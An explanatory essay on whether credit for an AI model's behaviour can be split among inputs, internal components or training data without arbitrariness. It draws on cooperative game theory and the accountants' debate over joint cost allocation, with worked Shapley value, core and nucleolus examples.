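# Whether credit for an AI model's behaviour can be assigned to inputs, components or training data without arbitrariness

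## What does it mean to divide credit for a model's behaviour?

Attribution, in machine learning, means scoring how much each of several factors contributed to something a model did. A bank might use it to find out which entries on an application form led a model to refuse a loan, and a developer might use it to find the training documents from which a chatbot learned a false claim. An attribution method returns one number per factor, and people tend to read the numbers as shares of the credit or blame. But when several factors produce a result together, it may be impossible to divide the result into parts that each belong to one factor, and the numbers may partly reflect the rule used to divide it rather than what happened. This problem is much older than computers, and accountants, game theorists, philosophers and judges have all argued about how to handle it.

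Researchers attribute a model's behaviour to its input, its internal components or its training data. A separate research community developed around each approach, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the three share most of their techniques. The most common technique is to remove part of the input, model or training data and see how the behaviour changes.

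Input features are the parts of a model's input, such as the words of a prompt, the pixels of an image or the fields of a form. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a made-up client profile with 18 fields, including age, financial goals and investible assets, and had each model recommend one of 13 financial advisers. An input attribution for that recommendation gives each of the 18 fields a score.

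Internal components are parts of the trained network, such as single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher can run the model normally, run it again with its internal signals scrambled, and then repeat the scrambled run with one component's original signal restored. That component's score is how much restoring its signal raises the probability of "Paris".

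Training data provides perhaps the clearest example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark built from fictitious facts, each of which a model can only have learned from the documents that state it. If the model repeats a fact, the credit belongs to those documents, but how much belongs to each one is a separate question.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide what its members produce together. A *player* is anything that can receive a share, such as a form field, an attention head, a document or, in older problems, a town that splits the cost of a water system with its neighbours. A *value function* gives the total that each subset of players would produce without the others. Eighteen form fields have 262,144 subsets, and the value function must assign a number to each. When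 the players are training documents, calculating each number exactly would require training a new model, so practical methods estimate the numbers.

A model usually cannot run with part of its input missing, so something has to stand in for an absent player, and this stand-in is called the *baseline*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common ones as all zeros, the population average, a random sample from the training data and a blurred copy of an image. The choice affects the scores. Pawar and colleagues tested two baselines on two of their models by replacing the client field that the model had named as most influential. Using the most different valid value changed the recommended adviser 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% when the field was marked as unknown. The order of the three fields that the models named was the same under both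 baselines, so the ranking seems more robust than the numbers.

A player's *marginal contribution* to a group is the change in the total when that player joins. If *v*(*S*) is the total for group *S*, player *i* contributes *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*). When this amount depends on who is already in the group, the players have an *interaction*, meaning that they produce part of the total only together. Interaction is different from correlation. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) gives the function 3*x*₁*x*₂, in which the effect of changing *x*₁ depends on the value of *x*₂. This is true of the function whether or not the two inputs tend to rise and fall together.

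*Completeness*, which game theorists call efficiency, requires that the scores add up to the total being divided. Scores can be called shares only if they meet this requirement, since scores that sum to 150% of the outcome are hard to read as a division of it.

### Two inputs and one unit too many

Take a model with two inputs and the formula

f(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂.

Both inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, move from a baseline of 0 to 1. The output is 0 when neither input is switched on, 1 when only one is, and 3 when both are.

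Each input can claim the unit it produces alone. That leaves one unit, from the *x*₁*x*₂ term, which exists only when both are present. If *x*₁ joins first it adds 1 and *x*₂ then adds 2; if *x*₂ joins first the figures swap. More generally, give *x*₁ some fraction λ of the joint unit. Its share is then 1 + λ, the share of *x*₂ is 2 − λ, and the two add up to 3 for every λ from 0 to 1. So the share of *x*₁ can be anything from 1 to 2. (Completeness alone would even allow 5 and −2. The narrower range assumes that each input keeps what it produces alone and that neither gets a negative part of the joint unit.)

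*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) uses this same function, and its formula for dividing credit gives each input 1.5 when the inputs are independent. This is the Shapley value, which averages an input's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The equal split is attractive because the two inputs play identical roles in the function, but a split of 1.2 and 1.8 fits the four outputs exactly as well. More runs would not help, because the whole function is already known and there is no hidden mechanism left to discover.

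Two simple rules fail to divide the total of 3. If we credit each input with what it does alone, the credits sum to 1 + 1 = 2, which leaves out the joint unit. If we instead credit each input with what would be lost without it, they sum to 2 + 2 = 4, which counts the joint unit twice.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Reversing each change alone would save 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. Making each change alone, starting from the first quarter's values, would add 1, 44 and 2, a total of only 47. The remaining 39 arises only when at least two of the changes happen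 together.

Sun and Sundararajan suggest that an attribution of this kind could be used to set the bonus of the procurement department, which negotiates the price. The department is held responsible for 44 of the 86 if the price change is counted before the other two changes, and for 82.5 if it is counted after them.

Without the joint term, the function is f(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *x*₂, and each input adds 1 whether it joins first or second. Its effect alone therefore equals the loss from removing it, and the two inputs' contributions add up to the total, so there is no question of how to split it. Someone still has to choose the baseline from which the total change is measured. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that choosing a value function and choosing a splitting rule are separate decisions: a splitting rule cannot repair a badly chosen value function, and the usual axioms for fair splitting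 do not determine which value function to choose.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Is it arbitrary to give each input 1.5? People who argue about this often mean different things by the word.

One meaning of "arbitrary" is that the facts leave the choice open. Every split between 1 and 2 is arbitrary in this sense, because each is consistent with everything the model does.

Another is *settled by convention for a reason*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses driving on the right as its stock example, and notes that most theories that trace something to convention hold that the alternatives are in some sense equally good and that the nature of things does not decide between them. There can still be reasons for choosing one. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought the axioms of geometry were conventions, and wrote that the choice among them "is guided by experimental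 facts; but it remains free". A firm makes a similar choice if it adopts the equal split because that split treats like inputs alike, and announces the rule before the quarter begins.

The harshest meaning of "arbitrary" is *chosen for no reason*. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Cass Sunstein describes a distinction by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. People *choose* when their reasons favour one option, and merely *pick* when they are indifferent, as a shopper does between identical tins. *The Concept of Picking* argues that picking is as desirable as choosing when reasons fail to single out one option, though it needs a different kind of justification. Tossing a coin for the joint unit would be picking, which might be acceptable for two anonymous inputs but would be harder to defend to a department whose bonus depended on the result.

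Much of the dispute over attribution depends on which of these meanings each side intends. The accountant Arthur Thomas argued from 1969 that the facts cannot justify any one way of dividing a jointly produced total, meaning that they leave the division open. A defender of the Shapley value who lists its fairness properties is giving reasons for a convention. Both can be right, because 1.5 can be a reasoned choice without being a measurement. They disagree only if the defender also claims that the fairness properties identify the one correct answer, or if the critic also claims that a division the facts leave open is worthless.

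Someone could also choose a rule because it gives the answer they want. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of scoring training documents. They found low agreement between methods that use different sources of information, such as the model's gradients (how its error responds to small changes in its parameters) and plain word overlap. They conclude that these families of methods capture different notions of influence that only partly align. Someone who saw the scores before choosing a method could therefore pick from quite different results and still describe the choice as a convention.

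### Five things an attribution might be asked to show

How much this matters depends on how people use the scores. Here are five claims they try to support with them, each with its answer for *x*₁ in the two-input example.

1. *The factor had an effect.* True: switching on *x*₁ by itself moves the output from 0 to 1.
2. *Removing the factor would change the outcome.* True: without *x*₁ the output falls from 3 to 1.
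3. *The factor mattered more than another.* False: *x*₁ and *x*₂ do the same alone and cost the same to remove.
4. *The factor accounts for a stated share.* A share of 1.5 out of 3 fits the facts, and so does any other figure from 1 to 2.
5. *Someone is to blame.* The outputs have no bearing on this.

Something can affect a model's behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose two training documents state the same invented fact, and either would be enough to teach it. Adding either document to a collection that lacks the other teaches the model the fact, but deleting just one from a collection that contains both changes nothing. Someone who removed documents one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and would discover the mistake only by removing both.

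Comparisons of importance also depend on the test. Pawar and colleagues tested each client field in two ways. In one test, they changed only that field and measured how often the recommended adviser changed. In the other, they kept that field, marked the other 17 as unknown, and measured how often the model still recommended the original adviser. These tests roughly correspond to joining last and joining first. Among the three fields that a model listed as most influential, the two tests' rankings correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.35 across models, where 1 would mean identical rankings). "Age mattered more than assets" may therefore be true on one test and false on the other without an error in either, but an experiment can check the claim if it names the test.

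Readers also mistake claims about shares for claims about what would happen if something changed. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have read a score as the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. That reading is wrong in the two-input example, where raising *x*₁ from 1 to 2 with *x*₂ still at 1 adds 2 to the output, not 1.5. A score of zero can also mislead. Suppose a model has a single input *x* and the formula *x*(1 − *x*), and *x* goes from 0 to 1. The output is 0 at both ends, so completeness forces a share of zero, although any small change to the input at 1 would change the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, warn against both inferences in general. As an example, they cite work on clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that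 certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's survival measure.

Blame requires a standard for what somebody ought to have done, which no value function contains. In the purchasing example, the exchange rate receives a share of the increase even though nobody at the firm sets it. The procurement department does negotiate the price, but the price's share would be the same whether a twelvefold rise reflected careless bargaining or a shortage that no bargaining could have overcome. Zhang and colleagues hope that regulators will use attribution to trace biased behaviour to discriminatory input patterns, and to find problematic training samples or copyright infringements. An attribution score might well lead an investigator to the right document, but whether the developer was entitled to train on it depends on a licence or a statute.

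## Why did accountants argue that joint costs cannot be allocated on the facts?

Every year, companies have to state how much each factor contributed to a result. Suppose a company buys a machine for $1,000 that will be worthless after three years of use. The machine brings in $278, $450 and $500 after running costs, so its total profit is $228 under any accounting method. But the profit for a single year depends on how much of the $1,000 the company chooses to charge against that year's revenue, a charge accountants call depreciation. If the company charges a third of the price each year, it reports a loss of $55 for the first year. If it charges $178 in the first year and more later, it reports a first-year profit of $100.

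Arthur Thomas wrote two studies for the American Accounting Association (1969 and 1974) arguing against dividing joint totals. His main example was the depreciation of assets that earn revenue together, but he thought the same reasoning applied to every allocation in a company's financial accounts.

### What Thomas required

Wetzel (1980), in *Game Theoretic Solutions Applied to Accounting Cost Allocation*, lists three requirements that Thomas set in 1969. An allocation method should be unambiguous, meaning that it gives one answer. It should also be defensible, and it should divide exactly the amount available, which writers on attribution call completeness.

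Two of these are easy to meet. "Charge a third each year" gives one answer, and the charges add up to $1,000. Countless other rules meet both, so the difficulty is defending one rule against the rest. According to Wetzel, the defence may start from axioms that nobody can conclusively prove, as long as the allocation follows from them, and it is stronger if the people affected accept the result. This fairly lenient standard matters for the replies to Thomas.

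Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, restates the central argument as a dilemma. Either a depreciation method has no theoretical justification, or it follows the revenue that the asset contributes. Under the revenue-based method, the accountant finds the yearly rate of return that the asset earns over its life, treats that return on the money still tied up in the asset as the year's profit, and charges the rest of the year's revenue as depreciation. The machine above earns 10% a year, so its first-year profit is 10% of $1,000, or $100, and the other $178 of the year's $278 revenue is depreciation. That leaves $822 tied up, on which the second year's profit is about $82. The calculation repeats each year until the depreciation charges add up to the full price.

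The rationale for this method is that the charges follow what the asset earns, but assets rarely earn anything alone. A bakery's oven and delivery van bring in money together, and the van would bring in none without the oven. When assets interact like this, neither has its own revenue for the charges to follow. Callen summarises Thomas as arguing that no unique cause-and-effect relationship connects a particular asset with the revenue, so every allocation is as justifiable as every other.

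### Two projects and one charge

Callen illustrates the argument with two investment projects. Project A is the machine just described. Project B costs $500, brings in $94, $250 and $250 in successive years, and earns 8% a year. A firm that undertakes both pays $1,484 instead of $1,500 and receives $450, $750 and $800, more each year than the two would bring in separately. Together they earn 15% a year. The revenue-based method gives the following depreciation charges, in dollars.

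| Year | A and B together | A alone | B alone | A added to B | B added to A | A, Shapley value | B, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | 178 | 54 | 173 | 49 | 175 | 52 |
| 2 | 561 | 367 | 215 | 346 | 194 | 357 | 204 |
| 3 | 696 | 455 | 231 | 465 | 241 | 460 | 236 |

In year 1 the separate charges of 178 and 54 add up to 232, which is 5 more than the charge for the pair. If A is treated as the first project, it is charged 178 and B is charged the remaining 49. If B is treated as the first, it is charged 54 and A is charged 173. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives A about 175 and B about 52. The firm's books could not show which project was added to the other, because the firm took them on together.

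Callen points out that the problem arises even when projects start at different times, because any new asset joins a firm that already has assets and will usually interact with them. An accountant could always follow the order of purchase and treat the newer asset as the addition, but that order doesn't show what each asset contributes to this year's revenue, which may need both equally.

Thomas (1971) measured how much the choice of allocation method matters by the *range of ambiguity*, which is how far the amount given to one recipient can vary with the method. If the only choice is which project is counted first, A's range is 5 in year 1, 21 in year 2 and 10 in year 3. These ranges are small compared with that of the procurement department in the previous section, whose share nearly doubled when the order of counting changed.

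However, the range depends on which methods one admits. Callen remarks that it would be just as reasonable to charge each project half of the joint amount. Project A would then bear 113.50 in year 1, and its range would grow from 5 to 64.50.

The size of the ambiguity also depends on what is being divided, and it is much larger when Callen's cash flows are used to work out a rate of return for each project. B earns 8% if it is counted first. If it is counted as the addition, it costs only $484 and brings in $172, $300 and $300, a return of about 25%. For A the two figures are 10% and about 19%. When Callen divides the cash flows by the Shapley value, A earns 14.3% and B earns 16.3%, so B now looks better even though it was the worse project on its own. A manager whose promotion depended on B's return would have good reason to care about the choice of method, even though the depreciation charges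 differ by only a few dollars.

### From "arbitrary" to "incorrigible"

In 1969 Thomas called the allocations in financial accounts arbitrary. By 1974 he was also calling them *incorrigible*, which Callen explains as meaning that nothing in the outside world can verify or refute them. According to Eckel's *Arbitrary and Incorrigible Allocations* (1976), Thomas considered this a separate and more important charge.

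If I guess that a jar holds 400 coins and have no reason to say 400 rather than 500, my guess is arbitrary, but somebody can count the coins and prove me wrong. Nobody can check the claim that project A accounts for 175 of the 227 in this way. Callen's example already gives the results for A alone, B alone and both together, without measurement error. Real firms seldom know this much, since they cannot rerun last year without the delivery van. But even a firm that knew all of it would have no evidence that 175 is right and 178 wrong. The same is true of the two-input function in the previous section.

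An incorrigible allocation, meaning one that no observation can test, can still be a convention with good reasons behind it. Some of Thomas's critics treat "untestable" and "unjustified" as the same thing. Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg, in a chapter of Young's *Cost Allocation* (1985), take "incorrigible" to mean "indefensible" and reply that a choice among methods need not be arbitrary or incorrigible. That is a fair answer to the claim that no method can be defended, but it does not address the claim that no observation can test the result.

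Thomas concluded from this that accountants should stop making these allocations. Eckel disputes the inference. He argues that incorrigibility is the underlying problem, that arbitrariness is only one form of it, and that Thomas reached his conclusion by assuming that accounts are meant to report market values. Eckel thinks that, rather than stop allocating, accountants can redefine income so that one procedure uniquely meets the stated objective.

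I find Eckel's point about what accountants claim for their figures the stronger of these. If they present a depreciation charge only as the result of a published rule, anyone can check it by redoing the calculation. The problem arises when readers treat the same figure as a finding about how much an asset contributed. Redefining income, though, helps only if its users can agree on an objective, and they would still be choosing the new definition.

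In *Matching and Incorrigibility*, Grinyer and Kouhy (1993) still described the apparently arbitrary allocation of many costs as a long-standing and unresolved problem. They were writing about matching, the practice of charging costs to the period whose revenue those costs helped to earn. Starting from generally accepted accounting principles, they proposed modifying and reinterpreting existing practice step by step to alleviate the problem rather than remove it.

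### Why firms kept allocating

Companies allocated common costs despite these arguments. Biddle and Steinberg describe a survey that Mautz and Skousen published in 1968 on costs that a firm's divisions share, such as research, advertising, administration and taxes. Of 346 firms with usable answers, 306 allocated such costs to their divisions. Among the 255 that also supplied financial figures, these costs averaged 7.83% of sales, while earnings averaged 6.29%, so changing how a firm divided them could turn a division's profit into a loss. Mautz and Skousen studied six diversified firms closely and found that changing the allocation method significantly altered the divisions' measured performance, including their ranking.

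Firms allocate joint costs partly because accounting principles and tax regulations require cost allocations. Shubik (1984) writes in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* that the accountant "wants the books to balance". They would not balance if a cost were left unallocated.

Many economists thought firms should not allocate common costs when making their own decisions. George Stigler warned that a firm would be irrational to let an allocated cost affect how much of a product it makes. He thought the firm should make the product if the price at least covers its minimum marginal cost, the extra cost of producing it. The firm pays its head office's rent whether or not it makes the product, so a share of that rent is not an extra cost. Shubik replied that "why bother" is a valid criticism only if the critic can offer a better alternative that a firm could operate.

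Thomas conceded in the 1971 article that an allocation may be unsuitable for general purposes and yet highly useful for a specific one. He thought this mattered for managerial accounting, the figures that a firm prepares for its own decisions, but he did not change his verdict on published accounts. The distinction makes sense because published accounts go to lenders, shareholders and tax officials with different purposes, so no single purpose can determine which method to use. A manager can choose the method that suits one decision and a different method for the next.

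Zimmerman (1979) suggested that one purpose of allocations could be to help control and motivate managers. A fixed charge for head-office overhead works like a lump-sum tax, leaving a division's manager with less to spend on perquisites. An allocation can also stand in for a cost that is hard to observe. Zimmerman's example, as Biddle and Steinberg describe it, is a university that pays a fixed fee for a long-distance telephone line. One more call adds nothing to the bill, but it may make other people wait. If the university charges callers part of the fixed fee, the charge roughly represents the delay they cause others.

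Biddle and Steinberg doubt the tax argument. Managers might not accept the tax if they could find work elsewhere. The charge would also have the same effect if there were no overhead to allocate, and its size need bear no relation to any real cost. A firm could test whether managers spend less on perquisites after it introduces the charge. If they did, the firm would have evidence that the charge is useful as an incentive, but not of how much overhead each division caused.

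There are cases in which a purpose, together with market facts, does fix the split. Jensen (1973), in *The Role of Cost in Pricing Joint Products*, studied a process that yields two products in fixed proportions, as a steer yields beef and a hide. Suppose a batch costs *b* and yields *a*₁ units of one product and *a*₂ of the other. At the prices that maximise profit, each product has a marginal opportunity cost, roughly what one more unit would be worth to the firm. If these are *c*₁ and *c*₂, then

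*b* = *a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂,

so the opportunity costs divide the joint cost exactly. Unfortunately they usually depend on demand, and the firm learns them only when it has already worked out the best prices. They come too late to help it set those prices.

Jensen found an exception, which arises when the firm's best policy is to sell some of the hides raw and process all of the beef. Suppose a packing house pays $1,000 for a steer and can sell a raw hide for $50 after selling costs. Processing a hide means giving up that $50, so the hide's opportunity cost is $50 and the beef bears the other $950. The firm can calculate this split before it knows the best price for beef, and can use it to help find that price. The $950 is useful for decisions about prices and output, but it does not show that the beef caused 95% of the steer's cost, and it would change if the price of raw hides did.

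Different users therefore need different allocations, and some have a reason to choose one that suits them. Shubik notes that a tax accountant wants to minimise a client's tax bill, while a tax collector may want to maximise revenue. A firm may want one set of books for the tax collector, another for shareholders and creditors, and a third for internal control. He gives the example of multinational oil companies, which had some choice over the country in which their profits appeared. At one time, he writes, even the most incompetent manager of a Venezuelan branch would almost certainly have reported enormous profits, while a competent manager in Britain had a duty to report losses. The two managers' reported profits therefore mostly reflected tax planning rather than their competence.

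Biddle and Steinberg's *Allocations of Joint and Common Costs* (1984) found that the large academic literature on how firms should allocate costs had only a limited effect on what firms did. One possible reason they give is that researchers often missed essential features of the situations in which firms want allocations. They call for matching allocation methods more closely to the decisions managers use them to make.

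### Do Callen's axioms answer Thomas?

Callen wanted to show that allocations need not be arbitrary or incorrigible even when assets interact. He recognised that proposing another method would not be enough, since there were already too many. So he looked for conditions that only one method could meet, and took three from earlier work by Jan Mossin on mergers:

1. If a project does not interact with the rest of the firm, its depreciation depends only on its own revenue and costs.
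2. If two projects do not interact with each other, the depreciation for the pair is the sum of what each would bear separately.
3. Projects with the same revenue and costs bear the same depreciation.

Callen says Mossin had shown that only the Shapley value meets these conditions. Accountants who accept the conditions have to charge A about 175 in year 1, and no longer have a choice between 173 and 178.

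This answers part of what Thomas said well. According to Wetzel's account of the 1969 requirements, a defence may rest on unprovable axioms. The Shapley value follows from stated principles and gives one answer, and its shares add up to the total. An accountant who uses it can explain why she did not use 178. A rule that always counted one project first would charge two identical projects differently, which the third condition forbids.

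Callen calls an allocation corrigible if it is the only one that satisfies reasonable criteria. This does not answer the charge of incorrigibility, because Thomas had asked whether anything in the outside world could verify or refute an allocation, not whether people agreed on criteria. Suppose half the profession accepted the three axioms and the other half preferred a rule that charged projects in order of purchase. Both halves could have perfect information about the two projects and still disagree about A's share.

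Callen's conclusion holds as long as the accounting profession is willing to accept the axioms, and the published version of the paper adds that users of financial statements must accept them too. He concedes that without a uniquely justifiable scheme such as the Shapley value, "Thomas is probably correct." I think this comes close to granting Thomas's main point, because Callen has replaced the choice of an allocation with a choice of axioms.

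Moving the choice from allocations to general principles is still useful, because people can discuss a principle before they know which division it will produce, then apply it to thousands of cases without a new argument each time. Biddle and Steinberg cite a later suggestion by Jensen that managers may find it easier to agree on axioms than on allocation schemes. In the preface to *Cost Allocation*, Young proposes that a fairness principle should be compelling enough that parties with diverse interests would voluntarily agree to apply it. He also says that cost allocation problems typically have no objective basis for attributing the costs to particular products or services. Young, who edited the book and supports several of the game-theoretic solutions in it, therefore accepts much of what Thomas said about the facts.

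It is harder to justify an allocation by agreement when the players are not people. Projects A and B cannot accept or reject a rule as division managers can, and Biddle and Steinberg point out that Callen's application departs from Lloyd Shapley's assumption that the players are decision-makers who evaluate their own prospects. The fields on a loan application and the attention heads in a language model are not decision-makers either. Any agreement has to come from the people who will use the scores or be affected by them, and their interests may conflict.

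The axioms also leave open what the accountant should divide. Callen offers two routes. The accountant can use the Shapley value to divide the cash flows and then calculate depreciation, or calculate depreciation for each combination of projects and then divide that. The results can differ because a rate of return does not add up across projects, although Callen treats the routes as equivalent. With his figures the difference is about a dollar at most, too small to affect the example. With other cash flows it could be larger, and the three axioms would not determine which route to take.

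Hamlen, Hamlen and Tschirhart (1980), in *The Use of the Generalized Shapley Value in Joint Cost Allocation*, listed uniqueness among the Shapley value's weaknesses because it leaves management no flexibility, whereas Callen saw uniqueness as the cure for arbitrariness. They proposed a generalised version that keeps most of the original's favourable properties and gives managers some room to choose.

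I think Shubik, who had suggested in 1962 that Shapley's axioms could serve as accounting conventions, describes their role better than Callen does. He writes that axioms in physics may come after people have applied a theory successfully. Accounting and corporate structure are human creations, so axioms there can come first, to clarify what people want from an incentive system or a fair division.

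Wetzel argued that game-theoretic methods in general, not only the Shapley value, satisfy Thomas's requirements. He then had 75 business students, in groups of three, play division managers who had to share the cost of a computing service, and compared their bargains with five allocation schemes. Three of the schemes, the Shapley value and two versions of a bargaining theory, were game-theoretic. Each of these gives a single answer, but a firm would still have to decide which to use, and people may disagree because they want different things.

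## Can axioms of fair division pick out one correct allocation?

Callen's reply to Thomas relied on a theorem from game theory, which shows that only one way of dividing a joint total meets a short list of conditions. Game theorists have proved several similar theorems, and they do not all lead to the same division. A small problem about three towns and their water supply shows why.

In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) imagine three neighbouring towns, A, B and C, that each need a fixed amount of water. The towns can build separate waterworks or share one. The table gives the lowest cost of supplying each group of towns, in millions of dollars.

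| Group | Cost | Saving compared with building separately |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 0 |
| B | 4.2 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 10.3 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 8.0 | 0 |
| B and C | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| A, B and C | 10.6 | 1.6 |

A and C save nothing as a pair because B lies between them. All three save 1.6 by building one waterworks, and they have to divide its cost of 10.6.

### Shapley's answer

Suppose the towns sign up one at a time, and each pays the amount it adds to the total cost. In the order A, B, C, town A pays 6.5, B pays 3.8 and C pays 0.3. In the order C, B, A, town C pays 1.5, B pays 3.8 and A pays 5.3. The Shapley value is each town's average payment over all six possible orders, so A pays 6.033, B pays 3.533 and C pays 1.033.

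Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Young sets out for cost problems:

- *Completeness*: the charges add up to the total.
- *Symmetry*: two players that add the same amount to every group pay the same.
- *The dummy condition*: a player that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- *Additivity*: if a cost has two parts, such as building and maintenance, dividing each part and adding the results gives the same charges as dividing the whole.

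Accountants have a practical reason to want additivity, even though it looks like the most technical axiom. Without it, a town's bill could depend on whether the accountant listed maintenance separately.

A and B can save 0.4 as a pair, and so can B and C. All three together save 1.6, which is 0.8 more than the two pairs combined. The proof therefore splits the 1.6 into 0.4 that requires A and B, 0.4 that requires B and C, and 0.8 that requires all three towns. C adds nothing to the first piece, so by the dummy condition it gets none of it. A and B are interchangeable in that piece, so symmetry and completeness give them 0.2 each. In the same way, B and C get 0.2 each from the second piece, and each town gets a third of the 0.8. By additivity, each town's saving is the sum of its shares, which is 0.467 each for A and C and 0.667 for B. Subtracting these savings from what the towns would pay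 alone gives 6.033, 3.533 and 1.033 again.

The conditions determined the result of every step. Every value function is a sum of pieces like these, some of them possibly negative, so the argument works for any number of players.

Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the conditions, including additivity, need to hold only for problems constructed from the original one by adding and subtracting the smaller problems that remain when some players stay out. The theorem therefore applies even if the towns consider only the one waterworks they have to pay for.

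### Other joining orders and other splits

The Shapley value gives all six joining orders equal weight. A different rule could give them unequal weights, or always use the order A, B, C. If *p*(π) is the weight of order π, a player's share is

φᵢ = Σ *p*(π) × (what *i* adds on joining in order π).

The *Weber set* contains every division that some weighting of the orders produces. Always using one order is a definite method. Tijs and Driessen (1986) point out in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* that it is complete and meets the dummy condition, but does not treat the players alike. Symmetry is therefore the condition that excludes it. Dropping symmetry while keeping Shapley's other axioms leaves the whole family of weighted orders, as *Value theory without symmetry* (2000) describes.

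When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a popular way of applying the Shapley value to a model's inputs, they stated that symmetry followed from another of their axioms. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) disproves this with a counterexample that has the same values as the earlier two-input function, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂. A rule that counts the inputs in a fixed order gives one of them 2 and the other 1. This rule satisfies the remaining axioms, so symmetry is needed to exclude it and give each input 1.5.

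Another way to relax the Shapley value starts from the pieces in the proof. The economist John Harsanyi called them *dividends* in 1959. A group's dividend is what it produces beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

*d*(*S*) = *v*(*S*) − Σ *d*(*T*), summing over every smaller group *T* within *S*.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members. Vasil'ev and van der Laan, in *The Harsanyi Set for Cooperative TU-Games*, study all the divisions that result from splitting each dividend in any proportions, as long as no member's proportion is negative. In the three-town problem, A takes part in dividends of 0.4 and 0.8, so it can save anything from 0 to 1.2. B takes part in all of them and can save up to 1.6. C is in the same position as A. The possible charges are therefore:

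- 5.3 to 6.5 for A
- 2.6 to 4.2 for B
- 0.3 to 1.5 for C

Weighting the joining orders gives exactly the same ranges, which are ranges of ambiguity in Thomas's sense. They matter most to C, whose bill could be five times as high under one method as under another. A's bill can vary by the same amount, 1.2, but that is only about a fifth of what A pays.

Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, explains that weighting the joining orders and splitting the dividends allow the same divisions when no dividend is negative, and that otherwise splitting the dividends allows more. In an example from Young, three players would each pay 6 alone, any two would pay 7 together, and all three would pay 11. Each of the three pairs saves 5, for a total of 15, but the whole group saves only 7, so its dividend is 7 − 15 = −8. Under any weighting of the joining orders, a player pays between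 1 and 6. Allowing any split of the dividends widens this range, as admitting more methods did for Callen's two projects, and the same player could pay 14 or receive 4 from the others. The Shapley value charges each player 3.67.

### Allocations that can be rejected

Some divisions of the 10.6 are easier to defend than others. Two-thirds of the people live in A, so charging by population would make A pay 7.067, B 2.827 and C 0.707. A would have little reason to agree, since it can supply itself for 6.5. Charging by water use is worse. A would pay 7.420, and B would pay 2.544, which is less than the 2.6 that serving B adds to the cost of serving A and C.

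The *core* is the set of divisions in which the charges add up to the total and no player or group pays more than its cheapest option on its own. Equivalently, every group must cover at least the cost it adds. If A and B together paid more than their 10.3, C would pay less than the 0.3 that serving it adds, and A and B would be subsidising C. In the three-town problem, the core consists of every division of 10.6 that keeps all three charges within the ranges above, which charging by population does not do.

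Rejecting that charge requires a fact, that A could build its own works for 6.5, and a principle, that nobody should pay more for joining than for staying out. Engineers can check the fact. The principle is natural when towns are free to refuse, and Young traces it to planning in the 1930s for the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams, before game theory existed as a field. Thomas was right that no observation could verify a charge of 6.033, but people who accept the principle can use observations to show that 7.067 is too much.

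The core can be empty. Young and colleagues note that this would happen if the shared waterworks cost 12.0. A and B would together pay at most 10.3, leaving at least 1.7 for C, which can supply itself for 1.5. This case is easy to resolve. The towns should not build the shared works, because A and B could cooperate and C could build alone for a total of 11.8.

The example with costs of 6, 7 and 11 is harder. The three players should cooperate, since together they pay 11, while a pair and a single player would pay 13 between them. But a pair that leaves pays only 7, so each pair must pay no more than 7. The three pairs' payments would then add up to at most 21, but they must add up to 22, because the sum counts each player twice. So however the players divide the 11, some pair would pay less by leaving. This is true even of the Shapley value's division, which still meets its four axioms.

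### A different rule with its own uniqueness theorem

When the core is not empty, it usually contains many divisions, so choosing one still requires a rule. The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler proposed in 1969, measures each group's gain over its own best alternative and makes the smallest gain as large as possible. It then does the same for the next smallest gain, and so on until only one division is left. In the three-town problem, the smallest gain is largest when each town saves a third of the 1.6.

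Young and colleagues also consider two variants. The *weak nucleolus* measures each group's gain per member, and the *proportional nucleolus* measures it relative to what the group could save by itself. The pairs A–B and B–C could each save 0.4 by themselves. Each pair can gain at most 1.6, four times as much, and both reach this only if B, which belongs to both, takes the whole saving. Under the proportional nucleolus, A and C therefore pay exactly what they would pay alone.

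| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 7.067 | 2.827 | 0.707 |
| Shapley value | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 |
| Nucleolus | 5.967 | 3.667 | 0.967 |
| Weak nucleolus | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Every row except the first is in the core. B can defend the last row by pointing out that A and C cannot save anything without B. They can reply that B cannot save anything on its own either.

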